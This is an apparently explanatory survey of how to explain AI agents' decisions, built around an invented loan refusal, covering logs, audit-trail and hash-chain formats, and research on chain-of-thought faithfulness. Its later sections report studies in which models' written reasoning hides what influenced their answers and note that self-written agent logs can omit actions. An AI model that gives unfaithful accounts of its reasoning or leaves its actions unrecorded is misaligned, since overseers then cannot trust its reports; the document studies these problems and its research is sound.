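# Explaining the decisions of AI agents to people and to other agents

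## What is an explanation of an agent's decision, and who needs one?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing actions over several steps. An action may be a message to a person, a request to another agent, or a tool call. A tool call is an instruction to an outside program, such as a document search or a calculator, and the agent reads the result before it chooses its next step. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service and risk management in finance among the areas where companies have begun to use such systems.

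An explanation of an agent's decision answers a particular person's or agent's question about why the agent made that decision. This is difficult because the decision follows a series of steps, often shared among several agents, and the cause may lie well before the step where anyone notices a problem. Most methods in the field of explainable AI (XAI) date from a time when researchers were explaining how one model turned one input into one output.

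### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender uses two agents and a scoring tool to handle loan applications. One applicant's file holds two payslips, an outdated one for 1,900 euros a month and a current one for 3,200. The retrieval agent, which finds documents, picks the outdated one. The decision agent passes 1,900 to the scoring tool, which returns a score of 540. The lender's cutoff is 600, so the decision agent refuses the loan. With the current payslip, the score would have been 630.

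A trajectory is the ordered sequence of an agent's states, actions and observations in one run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as

τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, …, sT)

where s is the agent's internal state at a given step, a the action it takes there, o what it observes in return, and T the last step. For the decision agent, s0 contains the application and the lender's instructions. The action a0 is a request to the retrieval agent for proof of income, and o0 is the reply: 1,900 euros. State s1 is the old state plus that figure. Then a1 is the call to the scoring tool, o1 is the 540, and a2 is the refusal.

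Choosing the wrong payslip is an action in the retrieval agent's own trajectory. In the decision agent's trajectory, the number 1,900 is an observation like any other. Someone who reads only the decision agent's trajectory will find nothing obviously wrong.

A log is an automatic record of events in a run, such as the decision agent calling the scoring tool at a certain time with income 1,900 and getting 540. A trace links log entries to show which step or agent called which, here from the refusal back through the scoring call to the retrieval agent. Either may contain everything needed to explain the refusal, but the system writes both before anyone has asked a question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, stresses that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is causal attribution, from which a layperson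 may learn nothing. In an explanation, an explainer answers a question from an explainee, and the answer depends on what the explainee already knows.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining a run

The two best-known XAI methods both explain a single prediction by scoring its input features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The simple model's weights are the explanation, which needs to hold only near that input.

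SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature a number φ so that the numbers add up to the model's output:

f(x) = φ0 + φ1 + … + φM

Here φ0 is the expected output when none of the features are known. To calculate the number for income, we reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected output changes when income is revealed, and average that change over every possible order of revealing the features. The idea comes from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

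The sum is easy to compute for a linear model with independent features. Suppose the lender's scoring tool is such a model, and a difference of 1,300 euros in monthly income moves the score by 90 points, or about 0.069 points per euro. If the average applicant earns 2,550 euros, the SHAP value for income is 0.069 × (1,900 − 2,550), or about −45, meaning that income lowered the score by 45 points. This correctly explains why the tool returned 540 for the input it received, but it is a bad explanation for the applicant, who earns 3,200 euros and whose income should have raised the score by 45 points. Computing φ more carefully would not show where the 1,900 came from, because that lies outside the function f.

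Zhu and colleagues argue that one cannot use SHAP to score the parts of a system the way it scores features. Shapley values require evaluating every subset of the parts, 2^n subsets for n parts, and most subsets of a pipeline do nothing useful. Without the retrieval agent, for example, there is no income to score. The argument seems a little too strong, since one could substitute a stand-in for the missing part, much as SHAP averages over missing features. But then the answer depends on the stand-in. If one replaces the retrieval agent's figure with the average income of 2,550 euros, the score is 585, still a refusal, so the retrieval agent appears not to have caused the refusal. If one uses 3,200 euros instead, it appears to be the whole cause.

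Chaduvula and colleagues tried something close to this on real runs of an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model. The agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark, and the researchers used a second model, GPT-5, to mark the record of each run for six kinds of fault. GPT-5 marked the agent as losing track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. The three most influential marks were departures from the user's intent (0.473), lost state (0.422) and incorrect tool use (0.415).

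A developer can use this ranking to see which faults matter across many runs, but not to identify which fault made a given run fail. Even the aggregate calls for caution, because GPT-5 marked the third item, incorrect tool use, more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). These percentages are rough, since the sample is small and the published rates imply 31 successes where the paper's summary counts 28. Each mark applies to a single run, but it shows only that a fault occurred, not that it caused the failure.

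"Which features drove this score?" is a question about one step, while "why did this run end the way it did?" is about every step and every handover. Zhu and colleagues describe errors that enter at one step, narrow the reasoning two steps later, and cause a visible failure only five steps after that. They also describe outdated memories that influence a decision without anyone seeing which memories the agent retrieved.

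### Faithful, plausible and contrastive

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. "The retrieval agent supplied a payslip for 1,900 euros, and that put the score below 600" is faithful. "You already carry too much debt" is plausible, since most people would consider it a sound reason to refuse a loan, but it is not faithful, because debt did not affect the decision in this run.

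"Your income is too low" falls somewhere in between. It matches the scoring tool's calculation but is wrong about the applicant. For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the system leaves something out and would fail a strict test. Jacovi and Goldberg add that readers' ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a reader who knew enough about the model to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

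Researchers disagree about what explanations are for. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause when the aim is to win a person's trust. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a convincing but unfaithful account may be the worst outcome in that case. The loan case looks much more like the judge's, because an applicant who believes the false explanation about debt may spend a year paying it down when she could have sent in a payslip.

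A contrastive question has the form "why this outcome and not that one?", as in the applicant's question "why did you refuse my loan instead of approving it?" Miller reports that people nearly always ask this way, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the actual outcome the fact and the expected one the foil. The foil determines which causes belong in the answer. When the foil is approval, the answer needs only the payslip and can omit whatever would have been the same either way, such as the cutoff and the applicant's debts. If the applicant asks instead why the case wasn't passed to a human, the answer concerns the decision agent's instructions, and the payslip hardly matters.

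Miller cites a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber in which the foil can be another outcome for the same person, a different object, or a different time. A rejected applicant might ask, "Why did you refuse me and approve my colleague, who earns the same?" or "Why refuse me now when you lent to me last year?" Answering each question requires different facts. Van Bouwel and Weber also hold, against most of the literature, that some why-questions have no foil and should be answered with the unbroken chain of causes. An investigator who wants to know how the refusal came about is probably asking one of those.

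An explanation is easy to confuse with a counterfactual or a justification. A counterfactual, in the causal sense, changes something earlier in the run. For example, if the retrieval agent had picked the current payslip, the score would have been 630. The foil is the approval that the applicant expected. A justification argues that a decision is a good one. "Applicants below 600 default too often" may justify the cutoff, but it doesn't explain how this applicant came to have a score of 540.

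### Five parties and their questions

| Party | What they want to know about the refusal |
| --- | --- |
| The developer | Which step brought 1,900 into the run, and does the retrieval agent pick old payslips in other files too? |
| The supervising employee | Should I let this refusal stand, and what do I tell the applicant? |
| The regulator | Did the lender follow its obligations here, does the same error affect other applicants, and who was responsible for checking? |
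| The applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what can I do about it? |
| An agent at another firm, acting for the applicant | Which document and which income figure did the lender use, can I verify that, and what correction would reopen the case? |

XAI researchers have long noted that different people need different explanations. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, define explainability as giving a targeted audience insights that fulfil a need. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for combining XAI methods, notes that a developer may inspect the data while a user affected by the same model asks what could change the outcome. *Interpretable to Whom?*, by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), goes further and derives each party's needs from its role. In one of its scenarios, a loan application, the customer-facing employee operates the system and passes on its decision, while more senior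 staff set the business rules behind it.

Developers want the most detail. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts audiences into developers, validators, operators and subjects, and for developers it puts technical faithfulness and fine detail ahead of everything else. A developer can use a full trace that would be almost useless at the lender's front desk.

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they use. Five were bankers and loan officers whose automated underwriting systems issue approvals and denials. The system had authority over the decision, but the workers still had to account for it to the customer, a mismatch the researchers call accountability-authority asymmetry. They conclude that such workers need explanations they can give customers and alternatives they can offer them. Five people are weak evidence about banking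 in general, but the clinicians in the same study, who had the final say, wanted help checking the system's suggestion rather than an explanation. An employee who can overturn a loan refusal needs both an explanation for the customer and help checking the system's decision.

A loan applicant may need only a sentence about a payslip, but that isn't enough for a regulator, who has to look beyond the one case. The group closest to a regulator in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* is validators, who need structured explanations that align with regulatory standards. Saeed and Omlin use a rejected loan application to illustrate why European data protection law makes explanation a legal matter as well as a technical one.

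These interests can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a scoring system they understand too well. Telling an applicant that the lender used the wrong payslip reveals almost nothing about the scoring, but a full list of feature weights might reveal enough to game it. An explanation can also expose other people's private information. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, imagine a ride-sharing app that must tell Bob why the taxi will drop Alice off before him. The best explanation may be that Alice teaches at eight, but she may not want Bob to know that. The lender faces the same problem with the applicant who asks about her colleague's approval.

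The outside agent is the hardest to place in the older schemes, although Tomsett and colleagues did expect machines to take over some of their roles. An agent can read a structured record that most applicants could not follow, so clear prose matters less to it. But it works for a different firm with different interests, and it has no particular reason to trust the lender's account.

### Origins

Explanation facilities go back to expert systems, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. The best-known is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 chapter by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, recounts how its explanations began as a debugging aid, a RULE command that printed the rule under consideration in the programming language Lisp. The team translated the rules into English for physicians.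 Randy Davis turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up from a question to the goal behind it, and added HOW to go back down. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the "history tree" these commands relied on, a record of goals that stored which rules had succeeded and why others had failed. They also wanted the program to explain why it had not reached a conclusion. Because the printed rule was the one the program had used, the answer was faithful more or less by construction. An agent built on a language model has no such rule to print. Even MYCIN's answers often failed to address the user's question, because the program did not keep track of the conversation and could misinterpret what the user was asking.

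Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the problem its modern form. They asked for agents that could explain extended activity, as a military robot might when it is debriefed after a mission. Such an agent would have to give its reasons for choosing a plan over the alternatives, report its actions at different levels of detail, explain where events departed from the plan, and use terms people recognise. They knew of no system that did all four, though they credited simulated combat agents from 1994 and 2004 with recording their decisions and answering what-if questions. Miller argued the same year that XAI researchers were mostly relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Work on agents stayed marginal for some time. When Saeed and Omlin sorted the research directions in 58 papers, they listed one paper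 under explainable agency and three under explanation between machines.

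## How does an explanation differ from a log?

A log of the refused loan might contain these six entries.

| | Time | Component | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:04:01 | Decision agent | Opens a session for the application |
| 2 | 10:04:02 | Decision agent | Asks the retrieval agent for proof of income |
| 3 | 10:04:03 | Retrieval agent | Searches the applicant's file and gets two payslips, A and B |
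| 4 | 10:04:05 | Retrieval agent | Replies "1,900 euros", source payslip A |
| 5 | 10:04:06 | Decision agent | Calls the scoring tool with income 1,900 and gets 540 |
| 6 | 10:04:08 | Decision agent | Refuses the loan |

If every entry in the log is true, a reader can see which component called which, when, and what each call returned. A careful reader will also notice that the search found two payslips and the retrieval agent used only one.

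The log doesn't show why the retrieval agent took payslip A rather than B. Payslip A may have come first in the search results or had a clearer file name, or the agent may have misread a date. All three explanations fit the log entries equally well.

The log also doesn't show what would have changed the outcome. The score would have been 630 with payslip B, but nobody ran the tool on that payslip, so the log has no record of it. To find that score, someone has to run the tool again with payslip B's figure of 3,200 euros.

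The log also doesn't show which rule led to the refusal. The cutoff of 600 is in the decision agent's instructions, not in the six entries. Those instructions may also include a limit on debts and a rule about sending unclear files to a human. The refusal came two seconds after the score, which suggests but doesn't prove that the score caused it.

If the lender also logged the instructions, the text of both payslips and the order of the search results, a reader could rule out some possible answers to the questions about the payslip and the rule. But a log of one run, however long, records only what happened in that run, so it doesn't show what would have changed the outcome.

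### The differences one by one

The system writes a log for no particular reader, and everyone with access sees the same six entries. An explanation has to suit whoever asked. For example, "We used an old payslip, so please send the current one" is a good answer for the applicant but nearly useless to the developer.

A log only records events, but an explanation should answer a question that someone asked, so an explanation can fail even when it is accurate.

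A log gets better as it gets more complete, whereas much of the work of explaining is deciding what to leave out. The log is defective if the search in entry 3 is missing, but the applicant loses nothing if the explanation she receives doesn't mention that search.

An explanation makes a causal claim. Entries 4 and 5 of the log record that the retrieval agent supplied 1,900 and that the tool then returned 540. The explanation "You were refused because the retrieval agent supplied 1,900" also implies that a different figure would have led to a different result.

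An explanation can therefore be false even when every log entry is true. Suppose the log also showed that the decision agent looked up the applicant's debts between the score and the refusal. "We refused because of your debts" would then fit the log, but it would be false if the score alone had determined the refusal. Conversely, an employee who correctly guesses that an out-of-date payslip led to the refusal has a true explanation, even if the lender has lost the log.

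### What three formats record

Engineers have proposed several standard formats for recording what agents do. The most general comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data for software. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span represents one call to a model, which produces either a response or a request to use a tool. The span's name combines the names of the operation and the model. Other conventions cover agents.

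According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and an event for evaluation results, version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while it reasons. The lender could therefore record the document search as a separate operation, and how much the retrieval agent wrote before it chose a payslip, but neither record would show a developer what the agent wrote. OpenObserve, another vendor, points out that debugging a bad answer usually means reading the prompt and the output, the kind of sensitive data that standard conventions avoid capturing by default.

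These conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they are marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

The traceability extension for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, has a narrower purpose. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent produces a ResponseTrace, a list of steps, each a call to a tool or another agent. If a called agent also supports the extension, its trace can be nested inside the caller's. In the loan case, the decision agent's trace would have one step for the retrieval agent, with the document search nested inside it, and one for the scoring tool. The refusal is not a call, so it would appear as a step only if the agent issued it through a tool.

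cz, in *A2A Traceability Extension*, a developer's guide, gives the fields of a step: identifiers for the step, its trace and its parent, the type of call, start and end times, latency, cost, tokens used, and any error. There is no field for a reason. Developers can attach attributes of their own, and in one of cz's examples a risk-control agent attaches its decision and a confidence value, but nothing in the listed format defines what those should mean. The error field would be empty for the loan, since every call succeeded. The extension is at version 1, and *Extensions in A2A*, a page of the protocol's documentation, lists it among example extensions. The same page tells developers to treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input, which would apply to a trace that the lender sent to the applicant's agent.

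The format proposed in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) comes closest to storing everything. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, designed it mainly for coding agents. It has two parts, a session log and process evidence. The session log should be as complete as possible, with the prompts, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts), its replies, and each tool call with its arguments and results. The process evidence is a short signed statement about the outcome. It lists the models used, an accountable owner and the result, and normally cites each session log by a cryptographic fingerprint. It can also list the tools, human reviewers and any policies given to the agent. The format is at version 0.1, and the October 2026 paper doesn't report on it in operation.

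In the loan example, this session log would contain both the 1,900 figure and whatever the retrieval agent wrote about the two payslips, which makes it a much better starting point for an explanation than a list of calls.

The statement can also include a prose summary. In one of Kainan and Hershman's examples, a customer-service agent denies a refund, and the summary reads "Applied the 14-day refund policy and denied the refund". This is the closest any of these formats comes to an explanation, because it names the rule behind the decision. But the format doesn't require anyone to check the summary against the log. In the customer-service version, whoever runs the agent may even omit the log if it contains another company's secrets, leaving the reader with only the summary.

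Kainan and Hershman propose a different kind of check, in which an evaluator such as a second language model reads the session logs and marks whether the agent complied with each policy. The evaluator could easily mark the loan run as compliant, because the retrieval agent used a genuine payslip and the decision agent applied the cutoff correctly. Unless the lender had a written rule about using the latest payslip, the run violated no policy.

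### The Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes the format that covers tampering in the most detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The second version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the status Sharif intends for it, but the IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual submission that is not in any of the IETF's publication streams. In a broader effort, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a meeting to form a working group on auditing agents, but the request was marked as declined on 6 July.

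Every record in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. Some specify the record, the agent and its version, the session, the time, the type of action and its details, the outcome, and how well the agent's identity has been verified. The others link the record to the previous one and indicate when it was written relative to the action.

The tie is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string, here 64 characters, and the slightest change to the text produces a completely different string. Each record stores the hash of the previous record:

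prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record, so everyone who hashes the same record gets the same result. "Hex" means the result is in hexadecimal.

Suppose the lender later wants its records to show that it had used 3,200 euros, and edits the record of the scoring call. The hash of that record changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The lender can update the stored hash, but that changes the next record's own hash, so it must also update every later record in the session. If the lender controls the whole file, it can do this and leave a chain in which all the hashes match. Sharif therefore recommends keeping a hash of the whole session in a separate system that only accepts additions, and also allows a signature on each record.

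Privacy law complicates this, because an applicant may have a right to have her data erased. Sharif's solution replaces an erased record with a marker that holds the original record's hash, so software checking the chain can accept the break. Anyone checking the chain then knows that a record existed and that somebody removed it, but cannot verify the stated reason for the removal.

#### Records written before an action

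The August version added a field for whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif's reason is that a record written afterwards can document what happened but cannot show that anyone checked the action first. If a policy blocks an agent's action, the system must write the record before the action would have taken place. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it must also write a record before any handover to another agent and before any action that changes something outside the agent. The lender would need one record before the decision agent asks the retrieval agent for proof of income, and another before it sends the refusal.

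An outcome of "denied" means that a policy blocked the agent, not that the agent turned somebody down. The loan refusal would be a decision of type "reject" with the outcome "success".

An early record rules out one kind of dishonesty, which is writing the record after a complaint arrives, but it still doesn't give a reason for the decision.

#### The decision record

The decision record, where one would expect to find the reason, requires only the type of decision. Optional fields include a hash of the agent's reasoning, a confidence value between 0 and 1, the number of alternatives it considered, and the name of the policy that governed the decision. Sharif's sample record for a payment of 500 pounds has the type "approve", a confidence of 0.97, two alternatives, and the policy name "payment-policy-v3.2".

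The policy name partly answers which rule mattered, though for the loan it might point to a forty-page credit policy rather than to the cutoff. The count doesn't identify the two alternatives or explain why the agent passed them over. The hash proves only that a particular text existed. The sample's reasoning hash begins 6b86b273ff34fce1, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single character "1". It is presumably a placeholder, but nobody could tell from the record whether the hashed text was a page of reasoning or one digit.

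Sharif's format deliberately forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, to protect personal data. In the loan case, the records would contain hashes of the messages that included the 1,900 and the 540, but not the figures themselves. A company that wants to keep the originals has to store them in a separate system and link them to the trail. If the lender did so, a regulator could use the hash to confirm that the reasoning the lender hands over is the text it recorded at the time. Without the originals, the regulator would have no text to compare with the hash.

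Short, predictable inputs are a partial exception. An auditor who knew everything in the scoring call except the income could find the 1,900 by hashing the call with every whole number of euros up to 20,000 and looking for a match, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second. Anyone else with the same knowledge could do this too, so the privacy protection is weaker than it looks.

Sharif says that the reasoning hash, the confidence value and the count of alternatives "support explainability documentation". I think they do so only by helping to authenticate an explanation, or the material for one, that somebody has kept elsewhere.

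### What a signature proves

A signer uses a private key to sign a record digitally, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this content and that nobody has altered it since. Kainan and Hershman state that it doesn't show that the content is true or includes every relevant fact.

In the loan case, the retrieval agent could sign its reply of 1,900 euros, the scoring tool could sign a record of the income it received, and the decision agent could sign the refusal. All three signatures would be valid and the records would agree, even though the applicant earns 3,200 euros. The agreement would be useful because it would show that the figure passed through the system unchanged, but the figure was already wrong when the retrieval agent returned it.

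Ensuring that a log is complete is harder still. Kainan and Hershman note that each way of capturing an agent's activity records only the calls that reach it. If the retrieval agent's search bypassed the recorder, the log would have no entry for it, and a hash chain couldn't reveal the omission. Their signed envelope doesn't prevent deletion either.

Sharif lets an agent with a weakly verified identity write its own records, but warns that it could leave things out. For agents with stronger verification, Sharif recommends that an independent component write the records, preferably with its own key. In AGTP-LOG, a draft hosted by the IETF (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries so that an agent cannot forge its own records.

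Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another individual draft, go further and have the user, the agent and the outside services each produce their own records. They also distinguish two guarantees. The first is that a record is authentic, with evidence about what software was running when it was made. The second is that the record existed at the time claimed, which a public, append-only log can establish. They concede that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, if all the parties collude, or if the model behind the agent is badly aligned.

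An independent recorder makes it harder for the agent to lie about what it did, but it has no more access than anyone else to the agent's reasons. A recorder that captured everything entering and leaving the retrieval agent would show two payslips going in and one figure coming out.

### Could a complete audit trail be the explanation?

Some engineers would say that this shows only that today's logs record too little, and that a complete enough audit trail is the explanation. Sharif's description of the format as a record of "what agents did and why" is close to this view.

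The view is right for some questions. Kühlewind's request lists who initiated an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. These are recorded facts, and a good trail is enough to establish them. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the user's own agent, a booking agency's and an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each handover is on record, the user can find where the "cheap" requirement was lost, and so which company to ask for a refund.

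The view also works well for a deterministic program whose code you can read. Suppose software, rather than an agent, applied the lender's cutoff with a rule such as "if score < 600, refuse". The log records a score of 540, and the rule shows why the software refused and what score would have been enough. The same applies to the scoring tool if it is a linear model. At about 0.069 points per euro, the missing 60 points correspond to about 870 euros, so an income of roughly 2,770 euros would have reached the cutoff. None of this requires guessing. MYCIN, with its printed rules, had the same advantage.

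Even here, the answer is in the log and the code together, and someone still has to pick out the part the applicant needs. But picking it out is a matter of presentation, and a defender of the view can fairly say that the record contained everything required.

The code that runs a language model does not contain readable rules for its decisions. The retrieval agent received two payslips and a request, and it produced "1,900 euros". Its code is mostly a long series of multiplications, with no line that corresponds to "take the first document in the list". Whatever made it favour payslip A is spread over a vast number of learned weights. Someone could record every multiplication and recompute the answer exactly from that record, yet still not know whether the order of the documents, the file name or the date had mattered.

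The log of a single run also doesn't show how likely the agent was to make a choice, which the developer needs to know. Models often pick each next word at random from a set of weighted options, so the same request can lead to a different choice on the next run. Suppose the retrieval agent would choose payslip A in seven runs out of ten. The log of this run has one entry for payslip A, and it would look the same if the agent chose A every time or only once in a hundred runs. Fixing the random numbers would make the run repeatable, but repeating the choice doesn't explain it. To explain it, the developer has to change something, such as the order of the payslips, and see whether the choice changes.

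Kainan and Hershman also log the model's reasoning, but this adds another event to the record, which may not explain the decision. Suppose the session log contains the line "Payslip A is the most recent, so I will use that one." A developer might find this useful and go straight to checking how the agent reads dates. But the line is reliable evidence only that the model wrote those words before it answered. The model could have written them even if it chose payslip A simply because that payslip came first.

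## Can an agent's own account of its decision be trusted?

The retrieval agent's line "Payslip A is the most recent, so I will use that one" is part of its chain of thought. The lender could also ask the agent afterwards why it chose that payslip, and the answer would be a self-explanation. Or the lender could give the log to a second model and have it write the account. All three accounts might use the same words, but they would be produced with very different access to the cause of the choice.

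A model writes its chain of thought before it acts and reads that text as it continues, so the text can help cause the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the chain of thought to the answer. But a prompt can also affect the answer directly, through computation inside the model that never appears as text. This would have happened if the agent chose payslip A because it came first.

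An agent explains a decision after making it, so the explanation cannot have caused the decision. If the agent answers in the same session, it processes the same text with the same weights, so it might recover some of what it computed the first time. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *From Plausible to Actionable*, arguing that a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other output, without access to information about how it reached its decision. If the lender asks a month later in a new session, the agent has only the records the lender gives it.

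A second model has only the records to work from. It may read them more carefully than the agent would, but it has to guess at anything they leave out, including why the agent preferred payslip A.

### Testing an account

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's decision and compare it with the model's account, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In a hint test, they add a cue to the input, keep the cases where the cue changes the answer, and check whether the cue appears in the model's account.

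Suppose the lender takes 100 files in which the retrieval agent picks the current payslip when it is first in the search results. The lender then moves the outdated payslip to the top and runs the agent again. Now the agent picks the outdated payslip in 40 files. In 8 of those, its chain of thought mentions the order of the results, and in the other 32 it gives only some other reason, such as the date. The agent has acknowledged the cue in 8 of 40 cases, or 20%. The share of all files in which the cue changed the choice without acknowledgement is

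0.40 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.32

Models choose partly at random, so some of those 40 choices might have changed anyway. If the lender reruns the 100 files without changing the order and the agent switches in 4 of them, reordering probably caused only about 36 of the 40 switches. The acknowledgement rate is then 8 in 36, or 22%.

A poor result shows that the account leaves something out, but the account may be incomplete even when the result is good. An agent that always mentioned the order might still omit the effect of the file name. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about high scores on hint tests.

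A simulation test relies on the idea that someone who knows why a model made a decision should be better at predicting its decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a second model a case, the first model's answer, and an altered version of the case. The second model predicts the first model's answer to the altered version, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

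NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 80% of the lender's decisions correctly without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations score 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. "We refused because the score was below 600" would help the reader, because it implies that the lender would have approved a score of 630. "We refused because of your debts" would lead the reader to expect another refusal.

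An explanation can predict an agent's decisions without correctly identifying what caused a particular one. If an agent usually lends sensibly, an explanation that describes sensible lending will predict its decisions well, even if the agent reached this particular decision in some other way.

### Hint tests from 2023 to 2026

The best-known hint test comes from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Both models are now obsolete, and neither was trained to reason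 at length before answering, as later models are.

In 2025, Anthropic tested two such reasoning models by adding a hint, like "the answer is C", to questions. The models usually adopted the hinted answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Also in 2025, Chua and Evans measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same reasoning training. Reasoning training seems to help, but the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the rate depends heavily on how researchers run the test.

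These tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The models saw evidence of the user's preference, then answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The evidence came either in the user's message or as a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

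Answers followed the preference in 43 to 58% of runs, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. As a share of all runs, like the 0.32 in the loan example, unacknowledged influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results.

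One remedy is to instruct the model to say where each piece of information came from and how it affected the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because they became less open about the user's message, which is not an improvement. More reasoning helped the two GPT-OSS models but made no clear difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

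The experiment used a single tool call that the researchers had written in advance, so it doesn't show what happens over a long run. A language model did the judging, and a second judge gave higher acknowledgement rates for every model but found the same overall pattern. The result is still discouraging for the lender, because the retrieval agent receives payslips as raw documents from a search tool, and models acknowledged influence least in that condition. The exact rates may not carry over, because a payslip is evidence and not a political preference.

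Hint tests look for causes missing from an agent's account, but an agent's action may also fail to follow from the reasoning it wrote. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with agents playing poker. Before each move, the agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they would need to justify a bet, the rule for choosing a move, and their decision. The move differed from the written decision 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a crude program to find the decision in free-form reasoning, the rate for Haiku appeared to be 26%, largely because the program confused moves the agent had only considered with the one it chose.

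The step from the reasoning to the decision was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%, restated a rule requiring a raise, and then only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such misapplied rules made up about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek's. All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications erred toward caution. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An employee can catch this kind of failure by reading the text, such as a refusal despite a score of 610 and a cutoff of 600. But to catch a false statement about which payslip is newer, the employee has to open the payslips.

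### Explanations given afterwards

Self-explanations do better in simulation tests than the hint results might suggest. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. In most pairs, the second case was a real entry from the same dataset that differed from the first in one or two features. The models explained their answers either before or after giving them, in random order. Every model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, with scores from 11 to 37%.

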